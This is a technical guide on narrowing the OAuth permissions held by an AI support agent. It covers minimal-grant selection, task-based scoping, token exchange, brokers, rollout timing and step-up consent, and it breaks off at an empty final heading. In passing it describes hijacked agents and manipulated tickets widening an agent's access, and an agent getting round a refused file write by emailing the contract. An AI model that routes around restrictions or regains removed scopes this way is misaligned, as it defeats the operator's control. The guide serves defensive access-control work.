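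Providers could remove these dilemmas by adding narrower scopes. Every competing grant covers the task, so a scope limited to the overlap of their footprints would cover it too and would be smaller than any of them. An operator can't add scopes to Google's list but can get part of the benefit by having a gateway refuse operations the task doesn't need. A stolen token used outside the gateway would still have its full footprint.

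An agent that requests its own scopes has to make this choice too. Xu offered six frontier models a mix of minimal and larger grants for 285 Graph tasks, told them to take the one that added the least authority, and recorded 1,708 decisions. The models picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time. They picked a grant that was smallest on all four measures only 66.7% of the time, partly because some sets of options contained no such grant. More worryingly, in 22.1% of decisions they passed over an option that was at least as small as their choice on every measure and smaller on at least one.

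Almost all of those poor choices were still minimal. Directory.ReadWrite.All, for example, reaches 32 times as many endpoints as the alternative, but it is minimal because it doesn't cover all of the alternative's endpoints. A test that only checks whether an agent's choice is minimal would count it as correct. The models were also inconsistent. In a separate run with more randomness in their answers, a model offered the same minimal grants five times chose the same one every time in 73.7% of cases.

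All of these were multiple-choice questions. A deployed agent has to write its own request, and could also ask for too little or name a scope that doesn't exist, so it would probably do worse than 99.0%.

### How MiniScope computes a set

Xu's search returns every minimal grant. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a system that returns one and then enforces it. It works as follows:

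1. MiniScope reads the provider's documentation to find which methods each scope allows. If all of one scope's methods fall within another's, it places the smaller scope below the larger one in a hierarchy.
2. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope splits the plan by application.
3. For each call, a solver collects the scopes that would authorise it.
4. The solver selects the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call.
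5. The user approves or refuses any scope in the set that the agent doesn't already hold.
6. A checkpoint compares each call with the approved scopes and attaches the user's real credential only if the call passes, so the agent never holds that credential.

Step 4 is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each scope s has a variable x(s), which is 1 if the solver selects it and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises

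Σ cost(s) · x(s)

on condition that, for every call in the plan, the variables of the scopes that authorise it add up to at least 1. This is the hitting-set requirement again, with a price on each scope. Zhu and colleagues set the price at the number of methods the scope authorises, though an operator can substitute another.

Weighting each scope lets the solver choose between grants whose footprints don't contain each other. For the BigQuery task, it would select the bigquery scope, which has a weight of 286 against 565 for the alternative. Grants can still tie. In the example with scopes A, B and C, the solver minimises 2x(A) + 4x(B) + 2x(C), and both {B} and {A, C} have a total weight of 4, so which one the user sees depends on how the solver searches.

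The solver can also select the wrong grant, because the sum counts an operation twice if two selected scopes both allow it. Suppose A allows operations 1, 8 and 9, C allows 2, 8 and 9, and B allows 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. The footprint of {A, C} is four operations, all of which B also allows, so {A, C} is strictly smaller. But the sum is 6 for {A, C} and 5 for B, so the solver selects B. Counting each operation in the combined footprint once would fix this, but would make the program slightly larger.

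Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would avoid the program, but it can grant more access than necessary when a method accepts several scopes, as 24 of the 37 Google Calendar methods do. For example, two narrow scopes with ten surplus operations each can together allow more surplus operations than one medium scope with twelve. This is rare on Google's tables. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows in which an agent took the narrowest minimal grant at each step, and the agent ended with the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of them.

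A subtler weakness of MiniScope's hierarchy is that it counts methods and ignores the data they reach. Zhu and colleagues found that Google Calendar's scope for public events allows more methods than its scope for events in general, so MiniScope ranks the public scope as broader, though many operators would consider it safer. MiniScope would also treat the delegated and application versions of mail.read as equivalent if both allowed the same methods.

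Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Notion, with requests that a language model wrote. They compared the solver with five models that received the same plan and table of scopes. The three proprietary models found the solver's answer, or one equally good by the solver's measure, in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open models did so in 20% to 34%. The study graded the models against the solver's answer, so a model that chose a different minimal grant that allowed more methods counted as over-privileged. Some of the models' errors may therefore have been defensible choices. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time.

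The solver also works on a deployed agent if it is given the agent's full list of tools as the plan. Zhu and colleagues applied it to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found that six requested more access than their listed actions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods included changing and deleting mail. Its Notion connector requested scopes that allowed 32 methods when 13 would have been enough. Those connectors may have changed since late 2025, but the check needs only a table of scopes and a list of tools, which the support agent's operator can obtain.

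When a user needs another task done, MiniScope keeps the scopes it has already granted and adds as little extra access as the task requires. An operator who wants to narrow an agent's access should run the calculation with no scopes already granted, because otherwise the solver keeps all six current scopes.

### One set for the whole job, or one for each task

The smallest sufficient set of scopes depends on what the operator treats as the task. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs two read-only tools. A common type of GitHub token would give it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. A token limited to reading that one repository would be enough for the summary, but not if the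 user then asks the assistant to fix a failing build.

A set of scopes based on past use covers everything the agent did during the observation period, as if it were one large task. The set is stable and rarely blocks routine work, but during any given task the agent holds scopes that only other tasks need. The alternative is to predict which scopes each task needs from its description before it starts. The agent then holds fewer scopes at any one time, but the prediction can be wrong for any task.

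*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured both the reduction and the errors. The test used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, and 15 permissions such as reading a database or sending external email. Each permission had a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. An agent that held all 15 permissions for every task had an exposure of 31, the sum of the weights.

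Noyan first limited the agent to a fixed list of permissions for the department, called a role ceiling. A classifier, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, then estimated from each task's description how likely the task was to need each permission. The system required a higher estimated likelihood to grant riskier permissions. On the 100 tasks held back for testing, the role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the exposure, and adding the classifier raised that to 84.4%.

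That second figure counts mistaken cuts as well as correct ones, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan therefore also reports over-granting, the share of tasks that received at least one permission they didn't need, and under-granting, the share that lost at least one they did need. With the recommended settings, the classifier alone under-granted on 21% of tasks. Adding the role ceiling raised this to 23%, because the ceiling blocked two more permissions that tasks required. With slightly looser settings, under-granting still affected 21% of tasks, and over-granting affected 23%.

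Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and precision, broadly the share of granted permissions that are needed, should be at least 0.90. No configuration met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested as an alternative classifier, reduced the share of tasks missing a needed permission to 10% on its loosest settings, but its precision fell to 0.70. The 21% rate comes from only 100 test tasks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%, but even 14% is above the limit. At a rate of 21%, if the support agent handled 50 tickets a day, it would lack a needed permission on about ten of them.

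The 84.4% reduction in exposure is close to the maximum possible. At the recommended settings, the permissions that the classifier granted had an average weight of 4.89 per task, of which only 0.53 was surplus, so a perfect classifier could have removed at most about 86% of the exposure. Further progress has to come from restoring the permissions that tasks need, which barely changes the exposure score but determines whether the agent can complete them.

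Real tasks may be harder to classify than those in the dataset, which a language model generated and labelled. The training and test tasks also came from the same six departments. Deciding what a task needs is partly a matter of judgement. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), the earlier paper that introduced the dataset, describes a check of 60 records in which a human reviewer disagreed with the model's labels 20 times. On a second check, half of the disagreements were attributed to the reviewer's mistakes.

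The same paper argues that a classifier should err towards granting too few permissions, because a missing permission only harms the task, while an unnecessary one helps an attacker. That is right for a single decision, but over months, a system that blocks one task in five gives its users a strong reason to ask for a broad permanent grant, which would remove the security benefit.

A more basic problem is that customers write the support agent's task descriptions, so a hostile customer could submit a ticket describing a problem that seems to require files.write. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can influence the description can make the classifier grant more scopes than the task needs, and tested only legitimate tasks. Surapani and colleagues raise the same concern about systems that derive permissions from natural language. The role ceiling still holds against a hostile ticket, because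 it doesn't depend on the ticket's contents.

For this reason, the two approaches work better together. The operator can limit the agent to the set of scopes derived from past use and let a classifier choose among them for each ticket. At worst, a manipulated ticket then gives the agent the full set, which it would have held all the time without the classifier. Whether the extra reduction justifies the failed tickets depends on how many scopes are in that set. A support agent with three or four scopes has much less to gain than one with 15.

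Written procedures can supply information that usage logs lack about what access an agent needs. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a method for training a model to delegate work to other agents, using step-by-step instructions that name the tools and files for each step. On a delegation benchmark, the precision of the model's file permissions rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, and the model also completed more tasks. Much of the file access it granted was still unnecessary. An operator could apply the idea without training a model, by reading the support team's handbook and noting which systems each procedure uses.

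### Deciding between minimal grants

The operator should choose the risk measure before seeing the candidate grants. Otherwise, they can pick whichever measure favors the grant they already prefer, such as counting operations to defend the bigquery scope or counting writes to defend the read-only credential. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. They describe the weights as an administrative choice rather than an estimate of expected loss, and have not tested how well the weights work.

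Applying the first two weights to the operations in Xu's examples, and ignoring administrative functions, gives bigquery a score of 574 and cloud-platform.read-only a score of 687. Lower is better, so bigquery is preferable until a write counts for about 4.4 times as much as a read. The result also depends on how operations are classified. If all 61 apparent writes in the read-only scope were really reads, its score would fall to 565, slightly better than bigquery's. For app registrations, the same weights favour the grant with more operations but fewer writes, by 337 to 549. Applying one measure consistently can therefore mean accepting the broader grant in one case and the narrower grant in another.

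Adding up the weights of individual scopes does not capture the danger of particular combinations. Parkinson and colleagues propose a rule that an agent must not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. The support agent reads customers' messages and sends mail, so under this rule it should not look for the order number in either the head of support's mailbox or a file store full of contracts. The operator could instead add a required order-number field to the ticket form, so that the agent needs neither scope.

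Combination rules work best on a set that is already small. When Noyan applied them to whole role ceilings, without the classifier, they reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in a forbidden pair, but the rules removed it because the department's list also included the other.

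Whoever approves the grant should see all the minimal alternatives with their footprints, as Xu recommends, instead of a single proposal. Tests on models provide some evidence that showing footprints helps. When Xu showed the six models only the names of competing minimal grants, they chose the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. Adding the number of operations raised this to 79.9% and reduced the share of choices that another option matched or beat on every measure from 32.3% to 12.9%. Nobody has run the same test on human approvers, but they can hardly compare a grant covering 355 endpoints with one covering 11 if the consent screen shows only the grants' names.

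The operator should then record the list of operations, the date of the provider's table, the grants considered and their footprints, the risk measure, the grant chosen and who approved it. Providers can add operations to an existing scope without changing its name, so a grant that was the smallest when it was chosen may not remain so. A reviewer can use the record to rerun the comparison on the new table and see whether the result has changed.

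## Moving a running agent to a narrower token

Suppose the operator has decided that the support agent needs only tickets.read, tickets.write and mail.send. The ticket form now has a required order-number field, so the agent no longer needs mail.read or files.read. A colleague will file the occasional corrected contract, so the agent doesn't need files.write either. But the agent is still answering customers with credentials that carry all six scopes. The operator has to replace those credentials without interrupting the agent's work, and make sure nobody can use the old ones to get all six scopes again.

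### Why a smaller request does not shrink the grant

The easiest change is to have the agent's software request fewer scopes. Under Hardt's rules, a refresh request can specify scopes, so the software could name three and receive an access token limited to those three. An operator who inspected that token might wrongly conclude that the job was done.

Two other rules undo the change. If a refresh request names no scopes, the authorization server treats it as a request for everything in the original grant. And if the server issues a new refresh token, that token must have the same scope as the one it replaces. The agent's access token has fewer scopes for an hour, but its refresh token can still be used to get an access token with all six. A thief with a working copy of the refresh token could do this, as could a hijacked agent that can reach its own refresh token, or an engineer who redeploys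 last month's version of the software, which doesn't name any scopes.

People who build authorization servers have been unsure whether a client's request for a narrower access token should also narrow its refresh token. In a 2024 thread on the OAuth mailing list, Sachin Mamoru of the software company WSO2 described a refresh token that lost a scope this way and asked whether this was correct. Neil Madden replied that under the standard a client can never narrow a refresh token this way. Mamoru then quoted the documentation of another vendor, Curity, whose server does narrow it. Parad (2024), in *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*, asked why Curity's behaviour mattered if the question was about the standard. It matters to operators because they have to work with whatever the server does. But the Curity passage also suggests that a client can restore the original scope,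 so operators shouldn't rely on the reduction lasting.

*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (IETF, 2026), a draft revision of the standard, lets a server issue a narrower access token when the agent refreshes its token, if the user has withdrawn some scopes since the server issued the refresh token. The server must then list the scopes in its reply, and any new refresh token may be narrower too. The draft doesn't require servers to support this, so another server might reject the refresh and make the agent start a new authorization.

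An agent also has no standard way to see how much its refresh token allows, because the server's reply lists only the access token's scopes. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a field that would list the refresh token's scopes too. It is meant for servers that deliberately pair a narrow access token with a broad refresh token, so that a client can get more access when it needs it. This pairing limits the damage from a leaked access token, but a hijacked agent could obtain the remaining scopes unless the server refuses.

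Under Parecki's proposal, a refresh that names no scopes would repeat the scope of the last access token, whereas Hardt's rules and the OAuth 2.1 draft restore the original scope. An operator can find out which rule a server follows by refreshing twice on a test account, first naming three scopes and then naming none.

### What each cut leaves standing

An operator can reduce the agent's authority in several places, and each cut leaves something behind.

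| Where the operator cuts | What shrinks | What keeps the old authority |
|---|---|---|
| The token request | The next access token | The refresh token and the grant |
| The agent's registration | The scopes the agent may request in future | Often, grants that users have already approved |
| The grant | Tokens issued from then on | Access tokens already issued |
| The agent's role at a resource server | What its tokens can do there, from the next call | The tokens' scopes, and access to other resource servers |

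The registration is the authorization server's record of the agent. For an agent that acts in its own right, this record usually holds or controls the standing approval, so removing a permission there takes effect the next time the agent authenticates. Reducing only the permissions in the token request would achieve little, because anyone with the agent's secret could request the full set again. With delegated permissions, the registration may determine only which permissions appear on the consent screen. On Microsoft's platform, for example, removing a permission from the registration does not withdraw consent a user has already given.

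A role at the resource server works differently because the server can check it on every call. The IETF draft allows a resource server to refuse a request even when the token carries the right scope, for example because the user lacks permission for that particular file. If the support agent has its own account in the file store, the store's administrator can remove that account's write access, and the agent can immediately no longer use an old token with files.write to write. The token still carries the scope, so it would work again if someone restored the role before the token expired. This approach fails if the agent uses the head of support's delegated authority, because taking away her write access would stop her from working too.

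A gateway can make a similar cut without changing anyone's role, but only for calls that pass through it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, specify a gateway that also changes the list of tools the agent can see. It shows a tool only if the agent holds every scope the tool requires and no other policy forbids it:

visible tools = {t : required scopes(t) ⊆ agent's scopes, and policy allows t}

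When the operator removes files.write, the tool for saving files disappears from the agent's tool list the next time the agent fetches that list. If the model's instructions still mention the tool, the model will probably keep trying to use it, and each attempt wastes time and adds a refusal to the log.

A lasting reduction in access therefore requires narrowing the grant, or the registration if the agent acts on its own behalf. A temporary block at the resource server or gateway can cover the time until the old access tokens expire.

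### Whether one scope can be removed, and who can do it

Providers differ on whether an administrator can remove one scope from an existing grant or has to revoke the whole grant and ask for consent again. Microsoft Graph stores a delegated grant as a record with an editable list of scopes, so an administrator with the right permissions can delete Mail.Read and keep the others. It stores each application permission as a separate assignment, which the administrator can delete individually. Google's token revocation service ends an application's access to every scope the user approved, so an operator who uses it to remove one scope has to ask the user to approve the rest again. Providers can change these procedures, so it helps to try them on a test account shortly before the real change.

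The person who can make the cut is not always the person who discovers the excess. Okta sells a product that looks for AI agents with risky scopes in other companies' applications. Its instructions, Okta's *Assess AI agents that have privileged OAuth scopes*, depend on who manages the application:

- If the company manages the application, an administrator reduces or revokes the scopes in that application's own console.
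- If it doesn't, the administrator has to contact the user who granted the scopes and ask them to do it.

Finding that user can be difficult. Okta's product records who was signed in to the company's browser when the application granted access, but Okta warns that someone else may have approved the scopes. The data also updates only once a day, so an operator can't use it to confirm a cut made ten minutes ago.

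In April 2026, Cloudflare added a page where users can see their connected applications. In *Securing non-human identities*, Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley describe how users can view an application's scopes there and revoke its access, but they don't mention removing a single scope. They also recommend replacing old API tokens with new ones in a format that leak scanners can recognise, but this rotation doesn't remove excess permissions.

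*Grant Management for OAuth 2.0* (Lodderstedt, Low and Postnikov, 2023) proposes a common procedure for such changes. Each grant gets an identifier, which the client can use to look up the grant's current scopes, revoke it or request a change. Two types of change are easy to confuse. A "replace" request leaves the grant with only the scopes that the client requests and the user approves this time, while a "merge" request adds those scopes to the old ones. If a grant had six scopes and an operator sent a merge request naming three of them, the operator would get a success message but the grant would keep all six. SIX's *Grant Management*, the documentation for a Swiss financial data platform, therefore requires a replace request whenever a client removes scopes.

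Under the draft, the user must approve the replacement set of scopes, even though it gives the agent less access. The head of support would have to sign in again and approve three scopes. The authorization server must then invalidate the refresh tokens from the old version of the grant, including the six-scope one, which leaves no time to test the new credentials while the old ones still work.

If the provider only lets the operator revoke the whole grant, the operator can register a second copy of the agent with three scopes, get it approved, test it, move the work to it and then revoke the first copy's grant. This takes more administration but works with almost any provider. It also gives the two copies separate identifiers in the logs. The main risk is that someone forgets to revoke the first grant, which leaves the company with an unused agent that still has six scopes.

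### A smaller token for each task

Even three scopes are more than most tickets need at any one time. An operator can narrow access further by using broader permissions held elsewhere to issue a separate, short-lived token for each task.

A running agent can get a narrower token through token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693. The client sends its existing token to the authorization server and requests a new one, and it can specify the scopes it wants and the server where it will use the token. To read one ticket, for example, it could ask for a five-minute token that carries only tickets.read and works only at the ticket system. The authorization server issues the token if its policy allows. The new token can also name both the user whose authority it carries and the agent using it, so the ticket system's log can show that the agent made the call on the user's behalf.

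The exchange does not cancel the subject token. If the support agent's own process holds the six-scope token and exchanges it for narrower ones, a hijacked process can still use the six-scope token. The standard also doesn't create a lasting link between the subject token and the tokens issued from it, so revoking the subject token may leave the narrower ones valid until they expire. For the exchange to limit the agent, separate software has to hold the six-scope token and give the agent only the narrower ones.

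Cloud platforms offer a similar mechanism called a session policy. When a program takes on a role in AWS, it receives temporary credentials and can attach a policy that limits them. The session can do only what both the role and the policy permit:

effective permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

A session policy can therefore only take permissions away. If the role allows reading and writing in a hundred folders and the session policy allows reading in one, the session can only read that folder. The program can't widen the session, but if it still has permission to take on the role, it can start another session without the restriction. As with token exchange, the agent should not request the session itself.

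### A broker that holds the wide authority

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a design that keeps the wide authority away from the agent. They built it for agents that change cloud infrastructure. In their example, an agent wants to open a firewall port for a new service:

1. The agent proposes one exact change, naming the firewall, the port and the range of addresses.
2. A separate approval service checks the proposal against company policy and signs a certificate for it. The certificate has an expiry time and a number that works only once.
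3. The broker checks the signature, compares the request with the certificate, and confirms that the certificate is current and unused. It also checks whether the firewall and its surroundings have changed since the approval.
4. If everything matches, the broker obtains a temporary credential restricted by a session policy to that kind of change on that firewall.
5. The broker's own proxy makes the call with that credential, and the broker signs a record of the outcome.

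The agent receives the result without holding the credential. MiniScope's checkpoint also keeps the real credential from the agent, but this broker obtains a new, narrower credential for every change. The broker needs the proxy because cloud permissions can't express every limit. For example, AWS can restrict a credential to adding rules to one firewall but may not be able to restrict which port the rule opens, so the proxy checks the port before forwarding the call. If neither the platform nor the proxy can enforce some part of the certificate, the broker refuses to act.

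For the support agent, a broker could hold files.write and let the agent propose saving one corrected contract in one customer's folder. The agent could then drop the scope and still do the task. This works only if the file store refuses write requests from everyone except the broker and the people who are meant to have access. An agent that still had its old six-scope token could bypass the broker, so the old grant must still be cut.

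In He and Yu's tests, the median delay was 28.2 milliseconds for changes on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 136.9 milliseconds for firewall changes on AWS. More than half of the AWS delay came from checking whether the firewall had changed. If the support agent made its 10 calls a second one after another, an extra 137 milliseconds on each would slow it to about four a second. A broker that handled only rare file changes would hardly slow the agent. The AWS version reached at most 240 requests a second before Amazon began rejecting requests for credentials. The paper gives the typical time to obtain an AWS credential as 46.7 milliseconds in its tables but 105.2 in the text, so that timing is uncertain.

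The temporary credentials still last longer than the calls they serve. He and Yu used the AWS minimum of 900 seconds. In that time, a thief with a copy could make 9,000 calls at the support agent's speed, though only calls the session policy allows. They report 60 seconds for Kubernetes, which is doubtful because Kubernetes normally requires such tokens to last at least ten minutes.

The broker blocked all 1,000 bad requests in each of nine categories, such as reused certificates and requests that didn't match their approval. These categories closely follow the checks the researchers had programmed, and the tests used simulated network failures, so the result mainly shows that the software works as designed. It doesn't show whether the approval service would reject a harmful but well-formed proposal from a hijacked agent. The broker also concentrates risk, because no agent can make changes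 if it fails, and an attacker who takes it over gains all its authority.

The support agent has three scopes and handles 50 tickets a day, so it probably doesn't need a broker for its ordinary work. A broker makes more sense for an agent that makes a few dangerous changes a day, because a short delay matters little and misuse of a standing credential could do a lot of damage.

### The change, hour by hour

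Before changing the grant, the operator can test narrower access by having the agent's software request fewer scopes at each refresh. On Monday the software starts asking for three scopes, while the grant stays at six. Calls that need the other three are now refused, which didn't happen in the earlier log-only test. If something important breaks, the operator restores the old request and the agent regains its scopes at the next refresh. Running this test for an hour on a busy morning takes little effort, but the grant itself still has to be narrowed afterwards.

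The real change happens on Tuesday. Suppose the authorization server can edit a grant in place, the resource servers check tokens locally, and access tokens last an hour. The agent last refreshed its access token at 09:40.

| Time | Action | What still carries six scopes |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | Record the old grant and update the agent's configuration and tool list | The grant, the refresh token, and an access token valid until 10:40 |
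| 10:00 | Reduce the grant to three scopes | The old access token; the old refresh token, now limited by the grant |
| 10:02 | Force a refresh and read the scopes in the reply | The same |
| 10:05 | Test the three kept scopes and the three removed ones | The same |
| 10:15 | Move the agent to the new token and delete its copies of the old ones | Any other copies of the old tokens |
| 10:20 | Revoke the old refresh token | Any other copies of the old access token |
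| 10:45 | Old access token expires, allowing five minutes for clock differences | Nothing |

The operator has to change the grant before requesting the new token; otherwise, the new refresh token would inherit all six scopes. The operator also has to update the software's configuration first. If the software still lists six scopes in its refresh request, the server may reject the request for exceeding the grant, and the agent will then stop when its access token expires.

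At 10:02 the operator needs to check the scopes in the server's reply, because the refresh can succeed even if the cut didn't work. If the reply lists six scopes, the cut did not change the grant. If the server refuses the refresh, the head of support may have to approve the new grant, so she should be available that morning.

The 10:05 test should include one harmless call for each scope. The agent reads a test ticket, adds a note to it and emails a colleague. It then tries to open a test message, read a test file and save one in an empty folder. These last three calls should fail with a 403 error marked "insufficient_scope", which in the IETF draft means the token is valid but too narrow. A 401 error marked "invalid_token" means the server rejected the token itself, so the test doesn't show whether the scopes are right. A "not found" error is also inconclusive, because the file store may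 have looked for the file before checking the scope.

By 10:15 the agent may be halfway through several tickets. It should finish each one with the token it started with and use the new token for the next. If it switched tokens mid-ticket, it might tell a customer that a document is on file and then be unable to save the document. Any ticket still running at 10:20 can go to a person.

Revoking the old refresh token at 10:20 still matters even though the grant now limits what it can fetch. If someone widened the grant again in six months, an old refresh token that was still valid might regain its full access. Waiting for it to expire is a poor alternative because the server usually doesn't tell the client when that will happen. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) proposes adding the expiration date to the server's reply.

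Revoking the old token could also invalidate the new one, because the 2013 standard for token revocation (Lodderstedt and colleagues) recommends that servers also invalidate access tokens that came from the same grant. The operator should make another test call immediately after 10:20 and be ready to refresh again. Revoking a token also doesn't necessarily end the grant behind it. The standard notes that a server may keep the grant so that the client can reconnect later, which is another reason to reduce the grant first.

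### The period when both tokens work

Some overlap is useful because it lets the agent finish its current tickets and gives the operator time to test. But during the overlap, the agent, or anyone with a copy of its old token, still has six scopes. Between 10:00 and 10:40, the holder of the old token could make up to 24,000 calls at the agent's normal speed.

The operator can shorten the overlap by reducing the lifetime of access tokens in advance. With ten-minute tokens, the agent could make at most 6,000 calls with the old token after permissions are narrowed, not counting any allowance for clock differences. Tokens already issued keep their one-hour lifetime, so the operator has to shorten the setting at least an hour before narrowing permissions. The agent then refreshes its token six times as often, which should add little load to the server.

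A gateway can end the overlap sooner. Signed tokens in Bertocci's format carry their time of issue, so once the agent has switched to the new token, the gateway can refuse any of the agent's tokens issued before 10:00. A thief who can reach the file store directly would bypass this check, so the store itself would have to refuse the old token. Resource servers that use introspection can refuse it once the authorization server has marked it inactive and any cached reply has expired.

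Overlap can also hide a failed change. Suppose the agent's software keeps both tokens and tries the old one whenever the new one is refused. Every ticket succeeds, so the operator concludes that three scopes are enough, and the failures begin only when the old token stops working at 10:45. Deleting the old token from the agent's storage prevents this. The logs should also show which token authorised each call, by recording the token's identifier but not the token itself.

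Refresh tokens cause a different problem on servers that use rotation, where each refresh invalidates the previous refresh token. If five copies of the agent share one refresh token and one copy refreshes, the other four hold an invalid token. When one of them uses it, the server can't distinguish a slow copy of the agent from a thief. Under the IETF draft, the server then revokes the current refresh token and the whole grant. A network fault can also lose the server's reply, leaving the agent with only its invalidated token. The draft's suggested alternative to rotation is to tie refresh tokens to a key held by the client. An operator who can't do that should have one component refresh on behalf of all the copies, and should switch to the narrower token while someone is available to approve the agent again.

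If the operator suspects that someone has stolen a credential, the agent's convenience no longer justifies keeping both tokens valid, and the change becomes an emergency revocation.

### Watching refusals and rolling back

Once the old token has expired, every call outside the three scopes should return a 403 error. The operator can sort these errors by scope and trace them to the tickets that led to them. A rise in 401 errors points to a fault in the rollout, such as a copy of the agent that still uses the old token.

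A refusal does not prove the cut was wrong, because the agent may still answer the customer correctly without that access. The operator should count the tickets that failed or needed a person because of a missing scope, and compare that number with the number from an ordinary week. The operator should also read some tickets where the agent succeeded after a refusal, because it may have found an undesirable way around the restriction. For example, an agent that can't save a contract in the file store might email it to the customer instead, which mail.send allows.

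Some agents treat every error as temporary and could use up the company's quota with the provider by retrying one refused call. The software should stop after the first "insufficient_scope" reply and pass the ticket to a person.

The operator should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. A reasonable rule would be to roll back if more than two of the first 20 tickets fail because of the same missing scope. Without a rule, the operator could restore the six-scope token after a complaint from an important customer, even if everything else is working.

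Rolling back is easiest before 10:20, while the old refresh token still exists. The administrator can restore the grant and, on many servers, the agent can use that token to get its old scopes back. After the revocation, the agent may need a new authorization and the head of support's approval, which could take minutes or most of a day. Before revoking the old token, the operator should write down the previous scopes, confirm that the approver will be available, and test a way to request the new grant.

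A rollback should restore only the scope whose absence caused the failures. If three tickets fail because the agent can't read an attachment in the file store, the operator can add files.read without restoring mail.read or files.write. The restored scope also needs an end date. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. The same question of who may approve added access, and on what evidence, arises when the agent itself asks for more.

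Restoring a scope doesn't repair the damage done while it was missing. Microsoft advises teams to practise reversing an agent's actions, such as the accidental creation of many tickets, as well as disabling the agent. Narrowing a token is more likely to leave work half done, such as a refund promised but not recorded. The support team can look for these cases in a list of the tickets open between 10:00 and 10:45.

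A task that comes up only once every few months probably won't run in the first week, so any refusal it triggers may not appear until much later. The operator should therefore keep the record of the old grant, and keep a named person assigned who can act on refusals, long after the rollout seems finished.

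## Deciding when removed access may be restored

The operator will remove some access that the agent turns out to need, and may not discover the mistake until months after the rollout. If the only way to restore that access is to find an administrator and rebuild the grant, the operator has a strong reason to restore all six scopes at once to avoid repeating the process.

Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already behave this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of them have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Software can also make a small correction needlessly hard. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a bug report by a user of the Cursor code editor, describes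 having to log out and repeat the whole consent process to add one missing scope. After doing that once, a user may well approve everything the next time.

### How an agent asks for a missing scope

An agent makes a step-up request when it asks, during its work, for a scope it doesn't hold. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, defines a procedure for these requests. Its current version is dated 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol). In November, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, announced a move to two releases a year.

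Suppose the support agent now holds tickets.read, tickets.write and mail.send, and tries to save a corrected contract. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the request proceeds as follows:

1. The file store refuses the call with a 403 error marked "insufficient_scope" and names files.write as the scope the operation needs. If an operation needs several scopes, the server should name them all at once, so that the user doesn't have to approve them one at a time.
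2. The agent's software combines the named scope with the scopes it has requested before, which makes four.
3. The software starts a new authorization for all four, and the head of support approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the software gets a new token and repeats the call. After a few failed attempts it should treat the refusal as permanent.

Most of these steps are recommendations. An agent that acts on its own behalf may give up, and tools that run on the agent's machine usually get their credentials from their environment and skip the procedure.

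Step 2 fixes a fault in earlier versions, which didn't specify whether clients should keep their old scopes. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, an account by the software company WunderGraph of building the feature, describes an endless loop that occurred when a client replaced its scopes with the newly named ones. Each new token lacked a scope that the previous one had.

If the support agent's software keeps its list of the six scopes it first requested after the grant is narrowed, a step-up request for files.write will include all six. The head of support will see the same consent screen she approved at the start, and approving it again will restore the removed access. The operator should therefore clear the stored list when narrowing the grant. The procedure also has no step for giving a scope back, so each approval adds to the agent's authority until someone removes it.

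The name "step-up" can mislead, because many login systems use it for asking a person to prove again that they are present. MCP's step-up procedure does not require this, according to WorkOS, which sells login software. If a user granted an agent administrative access three hours ago, the agent's call to delete a production database goes through without a new check that the user is present.

### Rules and people as approvers

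A fixed rule is the most predictable way to decide when to restore access. For example, a gateway could allow files.write for 20 minutes whenever a member of staff has marked the ticket as a contract dispute. A persuasive message can't change the rule, but it may change the facts the rule checks. If customers choose the ticket category themselves, a hostile customer can meet the condition by selecting "contract dispute".

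*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent systems, distinguishes information that may inform a decision from a source with the authority to make it. An agent can learn from a customer's message which contract is wrong, but the message can't authorise the agent to change it. The survey also covers Progent, a system that can narrow an agent's permissions automatically, as Parkinson and colleagues describe, but needs approval to widen them.

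A person can judge a case that the rules don't cover, provided the request contains reliable information. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the request from the issuing system's records, such as the task, the scopes requested and what the agent has already had access to. The agent's explanation is unreliable because a hijacked agent would write whatever the attacker wanted the approver to read.

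The approval should also cover a specific operation, as in He and Yu's broker, so that permission to save one contract doesn't also allow overwriting a folder. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar design called SUDP, in which the user approves a standard description of the operation.

### What the 93% figure shows

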